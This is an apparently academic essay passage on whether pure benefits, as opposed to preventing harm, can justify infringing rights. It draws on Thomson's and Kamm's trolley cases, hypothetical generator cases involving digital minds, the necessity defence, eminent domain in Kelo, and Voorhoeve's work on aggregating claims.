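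Thomson argues that the bystander may save the five because he makes something that threatens them threaten one person instead, and because the means he uses do not themselves infringe a stringent right of that person's. She illustrates the first point with two hospital cases. In one, a ceiling is about to fall on five convalescents, and the pump that would hold it up releases lethal fumes into a sixth patient's room. In the other, lethal fumes from the building next door are drifting towards the five, and someone can divert the fumes towards the sixth. Either way, five people live and one dies from fumes. Thomson thinks it is wrong to run the pump but permissible to divert the fumes. She calls this permission a "distributive exemption" because it allows people to redistribute a harm that will happen anyway so that fewer people suffer it.

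The second part explains why nobody may push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Pushing him would also make the trolley threaten one person instead of five, but toppling someone off a bridge infringes a stringent right of his even if he lands unhurt. The same is true if the agent only wobbles the handrail he is leaning on, because the plan still requires toppling him. Turning a trolley onto a side track, by contrast, does not by itself infringe anyone's rights.

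Thomson accepts, with some reluctance, that the bystander may infringe a trivial right on the way to the switch, such as by crossing the man's land or borrowing his nail file. But suppose a mayor has invited hospital patients to picnic on a disused track and guaranteed that no trolley will ever use it. Thomson thinks the mayor may not turn the trolley onto that track, because his promise gave the patient picnicking there a right against him.

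Thomson admits that it isn't clear to her why redirecting burdens, and nothing else, should be exempt. She finds the exemption plausible mainly because it fits our judgments about the cases. If she is right, killing one person to make others happier can never qualify for it, because those others face no burden that could be redirected.

However, the exemption distinguishes redirecting a threat from creating a new one, while the asymmetry distinguishes preventing harm from conferring benefits. Holding up the ceiling would prevent five deaths, but it is still forbidden. The technician in *Relief* is like someone running the pump, because he ends the minds' pain by causing a different problem for the neighbour. If only redirection could justify infringing a right, he would have to leave the generator in the shed in both cases. But Thomson's exemption is meant to explain when people may kill,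 and her later threshold for infringing claims allows lesser infringements that redirect nothing. So the lack of a threat to redirect may explain why nobody may kill to provide pure benefits, but it cannot explain why taking a generator to provide them should be harder to justify than taking it to end pain.

### Redirecting a cure

People can redirect good things as well as threats. *Thomson, Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (2022), a course handout, describes a case from Thomson's 1976 article in which six dying people are stranded on a beach. A Health-Pebble that can cure them is drifting towards one of them, who needs all of it. The other five need only a fifth each, and a swimmer could deflect it towards them.

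Thomson thought that whether the swimmer may do this depends on who has a claim to the pebble. If the five are villains who caused the one man's illness, he may have a stronger claim to the pebble than they do. If he has no more claim to it than anyone else, he cannot complain when the swimmer does something to the pebble to distribute it better, but "he can complain if we do something to him". In her 1985 article, Thomson says she had been "blundering around in the dark" in 1976, though she thinks some of the cases may still be useful.

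All six people are dying, so the pebble prevents harm, and the case does not directly involve pure benefits. Suppose instead that all six are healthy and contented, and the pebble gives a year of intense happiness either to the one or to each of the five. If nobody has a claim to it, deflecting it towards the five seems just as acceptable as before. But a defender of the asymmetry can agree, because the swimmer infringes no right when the man on the beach was only lucky with the current, whereas the neighbour owns his generator.

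In another variant, the one man is dying and the other five are content. Deflecting the pebble from him to the five so that they have a wonderful year seems terrible, but deflecting it to him to save his life seems fine and may even be a duty. Nobody has a claim to the pebble in either case, so the difference must come from what each person stands to gain or lose, as it did when the technician was running her own generator.

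### Thomson's change of mind

By 2008 Thomson had concluded that the bystander may not turn the trolley after all. Shaver (2011) sets out and criticises her argument in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*. The argument begins with a bystander who has a third option, turning the trolley onto a track where he himself is standing. He has no duty to give up his life. But if he declines to, Thomson thinks he may not turn the trolley onto the other man, because he would be doing a good deed by imposing on somebody else a sacrifice that he won't make himself.

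In the ordinary case the bystander cannot sacrifice himself, but Thomson points out that very few people would have done so if they could. Those who would not have done so cannot "decently" regard themselves as entitled to kill the man on the side track. She thinks even the rare bystander who would have given his own life may not kill the man, because the man has not agreed to give his and the bystander can permissibly do nothing. Thomson still thinks the driver may turn the trolley, since he will otherwise kill five people. She therefore returns to Foot's explanation, which no longer seems to give the wrong answer about the bystander.

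If this argument succeeds, the standard example of a lesser-evil justification fails, and killing someone to make others happier is even harder to defend. But Shaver gives a good reason to doubt the argument. Suppose someone would refuse to suffer a blackened toenail to save five lives. He can't decently regard himself as entitled to blacken another person's toenail to save them, yet he ought to do it, because five lives matter more than a toenail. His unwillingness to suffer the same harm himself reflects badly on his character but doesn't make the act wrong.

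Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, also rejects the argument. She distinguishes imposing a harm on someone from requiring him to volunteer for it. If a bystander puts a shield around the five, knowing that the trolley will bounce off it and kill another person, she thinks he acts permissibly, even if he would not have shielded them if doing so would have killed him. Kamm thinks the person in danger need not accept this and may send the trolley back. In Lillehammer's volume, William FitzPatrick argues that Thomson should not have changed her mind. Lillehammer reports that FitzPatrick's solution relies on reasonable norms for sharing the risk of death in public spaces.

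Shaver also considers a version of the argument that ignores what the bystander would have been willing to do. On this version, a person may impose a loss on someone else if he would have had a duty to bear that loss himself, but not if bearing it would have gone beyond his duty. Shaver does not discuss benefits, but this principle supports the asymmetry in the generator cases. If the generator belonged to the technician, he would plausibly have a duty to let his own food spoil to stop the minds' pain, but not to make contented minds happier. If so, he may take the neighbour's generator in *Relief* but not in *Top-up*.

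The principle is doubtful. It forbids turning the trolley, and Shaver is more confident that turning it is permissible than that the principle is true. He also notes that a bystander may be free to keep his own life because people may give special weight to their own interests, but that would not explain why he must give the same weight to someone else's life. Likewise, even if the technician is free to favour his own freezer over the minds' happiness, it does not follow that he must favour the neighbour's. The other half of the principle conflicts with Thomson's remark about blood, since people who ought to donate it may still refuse to let others take it.

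### Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm

Kamm agrees with Thomson's original view that the bystander may turn the trolley, but she doesn't think redirecting an existing threat is what makes this permissible. In one of her cases, nobody can divert the trolley, but the five people in its path are sitting on a large swivel table. A bystander can turn the table to move them to safety, but their weight will then set off a rockfall that kills one person. The rocks threatened nobody before, and the trolley never comes near the person who dies. Kamm still thinks the bystander may turn the table.

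Her Principle of Permissible Harm is meant to explain such cases. It applies to serious harm done to innocent people who threaten nobody, and it asks how that harm is connected with the greater good of saving more people:

- The harm is permissible if it results from the greater good itself, from a part of that good, or from means that have the good as their "noncausal flip side".
- The harm is impermissible if it results directly from something that merely causes the good, or if mere means produce the harm and the harm is itself a mere means to the good.

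The safety of the five is the "noncausal flip side" of the trolley's turning away. If nothing else endangers them, their being safe from the trolley is the same event as its moving away, not a further event that this causes. Turning the trolley is therefore more closely connected with the good than an ordinary cause is with its effect. Strictly, the flip side is only their first moment of safety, and Kamm adds that nobody should turn the trolley unless the five will probably live long enough for their survival to outweigh the other person's death.

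In the swivel-table case, the bystander turns the table, which moves the five out of danger. Their presence in the safe place is already part of the greater good, and it dislodges the rocks. The principle allows the harm because it results from part of the good.

Suppose instead that the bystander can save the five only by setting off a bomb beside the track, which will push the trolley away from them but also throw out a fragment that kills a passer-by. The principle forbids setting off the bomb because the fragment comes from the explosion, which is only a means to the five's safety and not that safety itself. The bystander would not be using the passer-by, since his death isn't useful to anyone, so the principle must forbid the act for a reason other than use.

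The principle may sometimes allow a harm even if it helps to produce the good. On Thomson's looping track, the man's body stops the trolley from returning to the five. But the trolley hits him only because the bystander has turned it away from them, and turning it is what creates the danger that it will return. Kamm thinks the principle might allow turning the trolley, but not giving it an extra push just to make sure that it hits him.

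Kamm also describes cases that the principle gets wrong. Suppose a tractor is about to crush the same five people, and the trolley, as it turns away, presses a switch that stops the tractor. Turning the trolley removes only one of two fatal threats, so it does not by itself make the five safe, yet it seems permissible even if it kills one person. She suggests that it may be permissible because it removes something that would prevent the greater good. This version of the idea no longer seems to require a threat to anyone, because things can prevent happiness as well as survival.

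### A trolley that would make people happier

We can test whether pure benefits count as a "greater good" by changing what the five people gain. Five contented passengers are riding in a trolley whose driver has fainted. The line ahead is dull but safe, and the trolley will roll gently to a halt. A bystander can switch it onto a mountain line, where the ride would be so wonderful that each passenger would gain as much from it as each of the five in the original case gains from being saved. But a man is trapped on the mountain line, and the trolley would kill him without the passengers noticing.

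Hardly anyone would think the bystander may switch the trolley, even though the harm to the man seems to be related to the good in the way that the principle allows. The man is not a means to anything, since the ride would be just as good if the track were empty. The five people's ride kills him, rather than a separate device like the bomb, and that ride is part of what is good for them.

Kamm might reply that the ride only causes the passengers' enjoyment and is not part of it. But a variation on another of her cases avoids this difficulty. In her case, five patients can cure themselves by harmless means, but once they are well, their normal breathing will stir up germs that kill someone else. She thinks it is permissible for them to cure themselves. Suppose instead that the five are already well, and that a harmless drug would fill them with such joy that their laughter stirred up the germs.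 Their laughter, like the patients' breathing, is part of the good they receive, but it would surely be wrong to give them the drug.

Kamm adds the requirement that the greater good must be something whose absence would give somebody a complaint. This can exclude both of these benefits, though she introduces it for a different reason. She draws it from a case in which a trolley is heading towards eight people. A bystander can turn it either towards one person or towards a life-support machine he owns and is voluntarily using to keep five others alive. Kamm thinks he should turn it towards the machine, although more people will die. The five have no right to his continued help, so they have no complaint if he ends it, whereas the one person would have a complaint about being hit.

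Such a complaint need not be against anyone in particular. If the wind blows a trolley towards five people, Kamm says they may still have a complaint, simply because they are not receiving rightful treatment. The minds in *Relief* might have a similar complaint about a software fault that nobody caused. The passengers on the dull line have no comparable complaint, and neither do the contented minds in *Top-up*.

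If the complaint requirement excludes pure benefits, however, the causal structure doesn't explain their exclusion. We would also need to explain why people can complain about pain that nobody caused but not about missing an equally large benefit. Saying that only harms give rise to complaints would assume the asymmetry that the requirement is meant to explain. An opponent could also object that the contented minds do have a complaint if someone could easily make them happier and refuses to.

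Kamm distinguishes the good at stake from the way an act causes harm. In one of her cases, a trolley is heading towards a man who can escape only by moving to a spot where his presence will start a rockfall that kills five people. She thinks he may move. The greater good cannot justify this, since five deaths are worse than one, but she says that some "important good" must still be at stake for him. If he were in no danger and moved there for a better view, he would cause the rockfall in the same way, but moving would clearly be wrong.

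One of Kamm's examples is similar to the generator cases. She says it might be permissible to take someone's car without permission to get a person to hospital, but not just to go for a drive. In her view, the person's need to be saved overrides the owner's right, and this reason is equally strong whether or not the driver had a duty to save them. Both trips involve taking the same car from the same owner in the same way, but a drive is a much smaller good than a life, so the example does not show whether a pure benefit as large as the harm prevented could justify taking the car.

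The trolley case looks different if the loss is also small. Suppose the only thing on the mountain line is the man's old bicycle, and the passengers will gladly buy him a better one. Switching the trolley is no longer obviously wrong, although it damages his property for the sake of a pure benefit. The mountain ride therefore strongly supports the claim that pure benefits cannot justify killing, but gives little support to the claim that they cannot justify infringing any right. It is also hard to imagine a ride worth as much as the rest of someone's life, and people who object to switching the trolley when it would kill the man may really be doubting that any ride could be.

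### Inviolability and being saveable

Kamm suggests that how harm comes about may matter because it reflects the relation between the people involved. When harming someone is permissible, he is *substituted* for others, taking their place in danger. When it is impermissible, he may be *subordinated* to them. This can happen because someone uses him for their sake, or because direct harm to him counts for less than using a device, such as the bomb, that helps them.

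Substitution may fit rescue better than it fits conferring benefits. The man on the mountain line does not take anyone's place, because nobody would have been hurt if the bystander had done nothing. But the neighbour in *Relief* does not strictly take the minds' place either, since they are in pain and he loses some food. If it is enough that he bears a loss to spare others a worse one, an opponent will ask why he could not also bear a loss so that others do not miss a great benefit.

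In other work, Kamm connects constraints on harming people with a status she calls *inviolability*. A person is inviolable to the extent that others may not harm her for the sake of a greater good. Her status depends on what others may do to her, not on what happens to her. If a murderer kills five people, they are still inviolable, because it was wrong to kill them. But if it were permissible to kill an innocent person to stop him, everyone would be less inviolable, including the five. On this view, a right against being killed expresses how much each person matters, and respecting it can be right even when infringing it would lead to fewer killings.

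Inviolability comes in degrees. Allowing a bystander to turn the trolley makes people slightly less inviolable, while allowing surgeons to take their organs would make them much less so. If we already allow people to harm one another to rescue others, also allowing it for pure benefits would reduce everyone's inviolability further, but so would any additional permission to harm. To support the asymmetry, we need a reason to think that allowing harm for benefits reduces inviolability more than allowing it for equally valuable rescues.

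A permission to harm people for pure benefits could apply more often than a permission to harm them for the sake of rescue, but this difference depends on how many emergencies there are. Emergencies are rare, whereas contented people could nearly always be happier, so the first permission could apply to someone almost all the time. This might seem relevant because what others may do to her bears on her status, even if nobody ever acts on the permission. In a world with constant disasters, however, the permission to harm people for the sake of rescue could apply just as often.

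A better reason is that rescue protects other people who have the same status. Someone who kills one person to save five can still think that every life matters enormously, whereas someone who kills a man to give others a wonderful ride puts their enjoyment above his life. That seems to show less respect for him, even if the ride is worth as much to the passengers as a rescue would be. This reason applies most clearly to killing. It is much less clear that a person's inviolability depends on whether others may borrow his generator.

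Critics object that being saveable is a status too. If it were permissible to kill one person to save five, people would be less inviolable but more saveable, because others would be allowed to do more to save them. It isn't obvious why inviolability should matter more than saveability. How far others may go to save a person might reflect her importance as much as the limits on what they may do to her.

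A view Kamm describes suggests a reply. It holds that rights reflect a conception of persons that is "the background to pursuing persons' good". Saving someone is one way of pursuing her good, so it matters partly because of the status she already has. Making people more saveable by making them less inviolable would then weaken part of what makes them so important to save. A critic can answer that the reply assumes inviolability is the more basic status, which the objection denies.

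One of Kamm's cases illustrates why being saveable might have limits. A man who cannot move is standing on the track in front of five people, and his body will stop the trolley before it reaches them. A bystander can carry him away but cannot move the five. Kamm thinks even an impartial bystander should carry him away, because the five's need for protection is not a sufficient reason to leave him there. Anyone who agrees must accept that people are not saveable by every effective method, even when saving them would only require leaving someone else where he is.

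The objection is weaker for pure benefits. A permission to harm some people to make others happier would make everyone more *improvable*, but this seems a less important status than being saveable. Someone who dies loses all future good, while a contented person who misses a wonderful ride keeps her life and everything that already makes it good. Relieving pain is not clearly like either saving lives or adding happiness. The minds in *Relief* will go on existing whether or not the technician helps them, so a defender who appeals to status still has to explain why ending their pain is more like saving a life than like improving a contented one.

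## How the answer changes with the right: body, property and law

A person's status may explain why nobody may kill her to give other people pleasure, but it is less relevant to whether a city may take her garden for a park. Governments take land for roads and parks, and they tax people to pay for orchestras and museums, which benefit people without rescuing anyone. If these practices are permissible and infringe the rights of the people who lose land or money, the strong form of the asymmetry is false for property.

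American law lets governments take property to provide benefits but rarely lets individuals do so, although it lets individuals break some laws to prevent harm. A government can tax people to build a concert hall, for example, but someone who took a neighbour's car to get to a concert could not cite that tax as a defence. Legal rules are evidence of what people have thought reasonable after long argument, but they don't settle what is right, since laws can be unjust and lawmakers also care about matters such as keeping a rule easy to apply.

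### The necessity defence

Someone who broke the law to prevent something worse can sometimes plead *necessity*, or a choice of evils. The best-known version of this defence is section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state legislatures. Under its central test, quoted in Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, the defendant must have believed that his conduct was "necessary to avoid harm or evil". The harm or evil he sought to avoid must also be greater than the one lawmakers meant to prevent by making the conduct a crime.

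Hawaii adopted the test in 1972 and added that the harm must be imminent. The commentary in Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Choice of evils* gives the example of someone who drives at night without proper lights to fetch help for a fire. It also defends a ship's crew who threw some passengers out of an overloaded boat that would otherwise have sunk with a much greater loss of life, because every life has equal value and so the larger number should be saved. Thomson's High-Threshold Thesis rules out adding up lives in this way. Although the commentary is more permissive, the only good it mentions is averting harm.

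Suppose the driver without lights is hurrying to a party that will delight everyone there. He almost certainly has no defence, because the test weighs one harm or evil against another. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong lists as the first element of the defence that more than one harm will occur. If missing the party counted as a harm, much as Thomson stipulates that missing a good is bad for a person, then every gain would avoid a harm and the words "harm or evil" would exclude nothing. The driver's own strong feelings about the party wouldn't help him either, because the judge or jury decides which harm is greater, as a criminal law text on vLex explains. Delaware's version of the defence, in PocketLaw's *Justification*, is even harder for him to meet, since it requires an "imminent public or private injury which is about to occur".

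On this reading, the necessity defence gives pure benefits no weight. This lends the strong form some support, but two considerations weaken that support. First, Hoffheimer's *Codifying Necessity* reports that the federal government and most states have refused to enact any form of the defence, even one limited to harm, and that the states that did enact one restricted it heavily. Second, lawmakers may simply want to discourage people from deciding for themselves when to break the law.

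Legal rules can also exclude justifications that seem morally sound. Under the laws of war, a defendant cannot justify a war crime as the lesser evil, even if it saved thousands of innocent lives. Blum, in *The Laws of War and the "Lesser Evil"*, considers moral and practical arguments for excluding this defence completely and finds none convincing. In Hawaii, the necessity defence also depends on who is in danger. A court there held in 1980 that a dolphin was not "another" whom a defendant could act to protect. If a court took the same view of digital minds, the technician in *Relief* might have no defence, although the minds' pain would be just as bad.

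### Breaking into a cabin

In *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, Feinberg (1977) describes a hiker caught in a blizzard in high mountains. The hiker breaks a window to get into a locked cabin and shelters there for three days, eating the owner's food and burning his furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thinks the hiker is justified but infringes the owner's rights, and so owes him compensation for the food, window and furniture.

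The hiker's debt, like the starving man's debt for the pie, suggests that the owner's right had no built-in exception for emergencies. Feinberg adds that sympathy or charity towards the owner would not be compensation. He contrasts the owner with an aggressor killed in self-defence, whose heirs are owed nothing.

The Minnesota Supreme Court reached a similar result about compensation when one party protected its property at the expense of another's. In 1905 a violent storm struck Duluth just as the steamship *Reynolds* had finished unloading. The crew kept the ship tied up, and it pounded against the dock. O'Brien (1910), in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co*, held that the dock's owner could recover the cost of the damage even though prudent seamanship required keeping the ship where it was. The jury had awarded $500 (Petersen, *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*). So a person can owe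 compensation without having acted wrongly, as Feinberg's hiker does.

Now suppose that the weather is fine and the hiker has a comfortable tent, but the cabin has a fireplace and a better view. He smashes the same window, eats the same food and burns the same furniture to have a more pleasant evening, then leaves enough money to pay for everything. He seems to have acted wrongly, even though the owner receives the same compensation as in the blizzard case. Paying for the damage is therefore not enough to justify causing it.

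The comparison supports the asymmetry less than it seems to, because the blizzard threatened the hiker's life, while the view offered only a pleasanter evening. If he instead faced a wet and miserable night, as bad for him as the pleasanter evening would be good, many people would say that he should put up with the rain. Some would still be more forgiving than if he had wanted the view, but the difference is much smaller than in the original cases.

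### Taking homes for economic development

*Eminent domain* is a government's power to take private property without the owner's consent. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires that the taking be for "public use" and that the owner receive "just compensation". In 2000 the city of New London, Connecticut, approved a plan to redevelop 90 acres beside a new Pfizer research centre. According to FindLaw's *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), planners expected the project to create more than 1,000 jobs and increase tax revenue. Nine owners of 15 properties refused to sell. One of them, Wilhelmina Dery, had lived in her house since her birth in 1918. Nobody claimed that the properties were in poor condition.

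The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the city could take them. Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that there was "no principled way of distinguishing economic development" from other public purposes the Court had accepted, such as helping agriculture and mining. He also quoted *Berman v. Parker*, an earlier case about rebuilding part of Washington, which said lawmakers could decide to make the capital "beautiful as well as sanitary", and beauty is a very clear case of a pure benefit.

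O'Connor (2005), dissenting with three other justices in *Kelo v. City of New London*, argued that in earlier cases where the Court had let governments transfer property to new private owners for their own use, the existing use was inflicting "affirmative harm on society". In *Berman*, 64.3% of the neighbourhood's dwellings were beyond repair. In a later case from Hawaii, 72 private landowners held 47% of the state's land, and lawmakers had found that this was inflating prices. The homes in New London harmed nobody, and O'Connor wrote that if a more productive use were reason enough to take them, nothing would prevent a state from replacing "any Motel 6 with a Ritz-Carlton".

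O'Connor's objection resembles the asymmetry, but it concerns whether the property is causing harm, not whether taking it would prevent harm. New London's unemployment rate had been nearly double the state's, so new jobs might have relieved real hardship. She would still have forbidden the taking, because the houses weren't responsible for the unemployment. In this respect her test is closer to liability than to a lesser-evil justification. She also accepted that governments may take land for a stadium, which mostly provides enjoyment. The majority rejected her test in a footnote, pointing out that the department store taken in *Berman* was not harmful.

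All nine justices therefore accepted takings for some pure benefits. Even Justice Thomas, whose separate dissent would have limited takings to property that the government or the public would actually use, listed public parks among the traditional examples. The justices disagreed mainly about whether the land could go to private developers. But they were interpreting a constitution, and the majority left the question of whether such takings are wise to public debate. According to FindLaw, many states later passed laws to limit them. California already allowed takings for economic development only in blighted areas, a rule closer to the asymmetry than anything in the Constitution. The New London owners lost their homes, but the developer never found the money to build, so the expected benefits did not arrive.

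The ruling does little to support the hiker who wants a more pleasant evening, or the technician in *Top-up*. Both sides agreed that a government may not take one person's property merely to benefit another private person, even if it pays. Justice Kennedy, in a concurrence quoted by Open Casebook, added that transfers intended to benefit favoured private parties are forbidden if the public benefits are only "incidental or pretextual". Individuals have even less authority to take property. If the New London developer's staff had changed Dery's locks and left a cheque on the doorstep, they would have been trespassing, no matter how many jobs the development created.

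One reason for giving governments more freedom is that a system of takings can benefit the people who lose by it. Someone who gives up land for a road uses other roads built on other people's land, and can vote against the politicians who planned them. Rodin makes a similar point about a planner who builds a road knowing that some drivers will die in collisions. He thinks it matters that the drivers share in the road's benefits and have a democratic say in how much risk to accept. It also matters that the deaths are unintended and result from the choices of drivers who know the risk. A road that only made journeys quicker would provide a pure benefit, so this example also counts against extending the strong form to every act that foreseeably leads to someone's death.

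The neighbour has no such connection with the minds in *Top-up*. They belong to no scheme in which he might gain from their property another time, and no public body has decided that he should contribute. A legislature could change that. Some early American states had Mill Acts, which let the owners of water mills flood land upstream if they compensated its owners. A miller with this permission could impose losses that an ordinary landowner could not. The hiker in the blizzard needs no such permission, but the Mill Acts suggest that what people may do for the sake of benefits depends partly on public authority, even when a private person does the taking.

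### A cousin's bone marrow

Property rights can give way to the public's enjoyment, but some rights over the body hold even when infringing them is necessary to save a life. In 1978 Robert McFall was dying of a rare bone marrow disease. As Broadview Press' *A Court Case Examines Whether a Man Can be Forced to Donate* recounts, his cousin David Shimp was the only suitable donor, and McFall asked a Pennsylvania court to compel him to donate. Healthy donors can generally regrow their marrow, according to Quimbee's *McFall v. Shimp*, but Shimp worried about the anaesthetic, lasting pain, and whether workplace chemicals had damaged his ability to recover. McFall gave what was in effect a lesser-evil justification, arguing that society may infringe a person's bodily security when there is no other way to save somebody's life.

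The judge refused to make Shimp donate, and McFall died without the transplant. In the passage from *McFall v. Shimp* on Counsel Stack, the judge called Shimp's refusal "morally indefensible" but said that forcing him to donate would "defeat the sanctity of the individual". He also feared that it would set a rule with no limits.

The loss to Shimp would probably have been much smaller than the loss to McFall. On Thomson's measure of stringency, that makes it hard to explain why nobody may take marrow from an unwilling donor when the risks are small. Yet she says people may not take blood from those who refuse to give it. Perhaps using someone's body as a supply of tissue is especially hard to justify, even when it does little damage. The judge's worry about limits suggests a different explanation: courts should not intervene because they could not trust themselves to stop at marrow.

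If even saving a life cannot justify taking someone's marrow, we don't need the asymmetry to explain why nobody may take it to make a contented person happier. Nor do we need it to explain one of Feinberg's examples. He says that everyone who believes in a right to life would agree that it is always wrong to shoot a normal adult in the back of the head to buy luxuries with his money. But it would also be wrong to shoot him to buy medicine for a dying child.

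To test the asymmetry, we need rights that can give way to some goods, and people's claim to their own time and labour may be one. Many people think a state may conscript citizens to fight off an invasion, but hardly anyone thinks it may conscript violinists because its orchestras are short of players. The same people may happily accept being taxed to pay violinists. The example isn't decisive, because an invasion threatens far more than a shortage of violinists does, but it suggests that benefits which justify taking people's money may not justify taking control of their working lives.

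### Why property gives way

One explanation is that property rights are usually less stringent than rights over the body. Suppose it takes ten units of good to override someone's claim to a strip of land and a thousand to override his claim to his marrow. If pure benefits count for a tenth of their size, a park that gives people 200 units of enjoyment counts for twenty, which is enough to override the claim to the land but far too little to override the claim to the marrow. So the weak form can allow taking the land for the park without allowing anyone to harvest marrow for the same amount of enjoyment. The strong form gives that enjoyment no weight, so its defender must either condemn taking the land or restrict the strong form to more stringent rights.

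Lower stringency cannot be the whole explanation, though. Dery would have lost her house, and the public would have gained the same jobs, whether the city took the house or the developer's staff moved in and left a cheque. Her claim to the house was equally stringent in both cases, yet the law allowed only the city to act. Restricting the strong form to stringent rights also gives odd results. A house where someone has lived for over eighty years matters far more to her than a cabin window does to its owner, so a restricted strong form should protect the house before the window.

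Rodin offers a different explanation of why infringing property rights is easier to justify. He thinks it may be justifiable to burn an acre of someone's land to stop a wildfire from engulfing five acres, but not to kill an innocent person intentionally to save five others. This is partly because life matters more than property, but also because money can make up for most property losses. When someone justifiably infringes a property right, the right turns into a right to compensation. Nothing can restore what a victim loses through death or grievous injury, so in Rodin's phrase the harm "departs the system of rights altogether".

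Rodin does not apply this idea to pure benefits. If we do, it suggests that the strong form of the asymmetry holds only for losses that cannot be compensated. For other losses, either the weak form holds or there is no asymmetry. But this rule seems to misclassify some losses. Shimp's marrow would probably have grown back, and he could have been paid for his trouble. Justice Thomas thought that nothing could compensate people for the personal value of their home or the indignity of being forced out of it. Tax is also hard to classify, because a government that paid each taxpayer back would have nothing left to spend.

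The hiker who wants a pleasanter evening is still in the wrong even if he compensates the owner. This fits Rodin's account, on which even someone who intends to pay in full needs a significant justification. The owner still bears losses and risks that he has a right not to bear. He may have been saving the wine for his daughter's wedding, and the hiker's cheque may bounce.

Still, compensation seems to play a different role when the good is a pure benefit. The hiker in the blizzard may break in even if he will never be able to repay the owner. Taking a garden for a park would be much harder to defend if the city could not afford to pay the owner. The law has the same pattern. The Fifth Amendment makes payment a condition of taking property for public use, while Hawaii's necessity defence does not require that the defendant be able to pay. A defender of the weak form could hold that a pure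 benefit can override a property right only if the owner receives full compensation, whereas preventing a serious harm can override it even if he is never compensated. On that view, the technician in *Top-up* would need at least to replace the neighbour's food and pay him for the use of the generator.

The remaining explanation is that property rights have built-in exceptions, so taxes and takings don't infringe them. On this view, people own only what the law leaves them after providing for taxes, roads and parks. Taxing people to fund an opera house is then not a counterexample to the strong form, which restricts only infringements, and it doesn't affect the weak form either. Anyone who accepts either form can therefore also support public funding for the arts.

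Feinberg's point about compensation counts against extending this explanation to takings. If Dery had no right to keep her house once the city wanted it, it is hard to see why the city owed her anything. The owners in New London objected in principle to losing their homes, as O'Connor emphasised, and weren't holding out for more money. This makes it harder to reply that Dery's right was always a right either to keep the house or to receive its price. The built-in exception is more plausible for taxes, since people don't usually think a government owes them compensation for collecting a fair tax.

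This explanation also depends on a disputed view of ownership. If people fully own their earnings before tax, a tax for the opera takes their property to provide a pure benefit. A defender of the strong form must say that the tax is unjust, as some libertarians would, while a defender of the weak form can accept it if the opera does enough good. If people don't fully own those earnings, we can't draw conclusions about the neighbour from the opera case, because no law has given the technician a share in the neighbour's generator.

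## Whether size, urgency or framing explains the difference

A hiker who breaks into a cabin to enjoy its fireplace gains far less than one who breaks in to survive a blizzard, and many other examples of pure benefits involve equally small gains. An opponent of the asymmetry can therefore say that people are reacting to how small the benefits are, and would react the same way to small harms. Or perhaps contented people need help less urgently than people in pain, or people react more strongly to losses than to gains. If one of these fully explained our judgments, we would not need a separate principle about benefits to account for why taking the neighbour's generator seems worse in *Top-up*.

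### Jones and the broadcast

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon compares one man's pain with the enjoyment of millions, in a passage quoted in Bertram's *Philosophers and the World Cup* (2006). Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station, mashing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Nobody can free him without turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, and a World Cup match has an hour left. His injury will not get worse if he waits. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him now, however many people are watching.

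The case concerns rescue rather than the infringement of rights. Leaving Jones where he is would fail to help him, but it would not take anything from him or do anything to him. So we can't infer from Scanlon's verdict what people may do to an innocent person for the sake of others. But the case does compare relieving pain with providing pure benefits, and Scanlon's verdict is that relieving Jones's pain takes priority however many people would benefit.

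Bertram doubts that most people share the verdict, though this may be partly because the case involves football. One of his readers suggests that the case works because rescuing Jones spares him a harm, while the viewers only miss a benefit. The reader adds that few people think preventing harm always takes priority.

We can test the reader's suggestion by supposing that turning off the transmitter would give each viewer a mild headache for fifteen minutes. There would then be harm on both sides, but it still seems that we should free Jones. So his case gives little support to the asymmetry, because small harms spread over millions of people don't outweigh his pain any more than small pleasures do. People showed a similar concern about concentrated suffering in an experiment described in Neuroscience News. They had to divide real exposure to uncomfortable, icy cold between one person and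 a group, and on average they gave the group 68 extra seconds to spare the individual.

Now suppose that only one woman is watching, and that the next fifteen minutes will be as good for her as an hour of shocks is bad for Jones. It still seems that we should free him. The benefit is large and goes to one person, so size can't be the whole explanation. Size can't explain the generator cases either, since each mind gains ten units in both *Relief* and *Top-up*. As with the mountain ride, though, an opponent can reply that we aren't really imagining a benefit that large.

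### Which claims are large enough to count

Kamm's argument about sore throats explains why small goods might not count even in large numbers. Suppose a doctor can save only one of two strangers, and if she saves the second, she will have enough medicine left to cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat is irrelevant to the choice. In her view, each stranger should have an equal chance of being saved, and it would be disrespectful to let one of them die for the sake of curing a sore throat.

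In *Why sore throats don’t aggregate against a life, but arms do*, Voorhoeve discusses Kamm's principle for a related choice, between one life and many sore throats. On this principle, anyone who is otherwise fine has a duty to suffer a sore throat to save another person's life. As long as each person has this duty, "no number of the small losses can be aggregated to outweigh saving the life". Voorhoeve explains the principle as a kind of unanimity. If we imagine ourselves in each person's position, with as much concern for ourselves as morality permits, we will always agree that the dying person should have priority.

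Voorhoeve builds on this idea in a general rule, which he first set out in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014). Each person who stands to gain has a claim, which is stronger the more she would gain and the worse off she would be without help. But a claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim. We should then choose the option for which the claims that count have the greatest total strength.

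Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, decides whether a claim is strong enough to count against the strongest claim by asking whether the person who has it could permissibly put it first if only the two claimants were involved. A person facing paraplegia may use her own resources to save herself from it instead of saving a dying stranger, so enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death. Because a person may not put curing her own headache before saving the stranger, no number of headaches can outweigh a death. Kamm, however, has argued that even 10,000 cases of paraplegia cannot jointly outweigh one death, which Voorhoeve finds very implausible as a policy for a public health service.

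In an online survey that Voorhoeve reports, 63.9% of 532 respondents agreed with him that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death but no number of headaches could. Another 31.2% thought that no number of either could, and 4.1% thought that enough of either could. Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, and he warns that people interested in the topic were probably more likely to answer.

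To apply the rule to Jones, we can give his claim a strength of 100 and suppose that a claim counts only if it is at least a fifth as strong as the strongest one. Both figures are invented, and the strength of each claim already reflects how badly off the person is.

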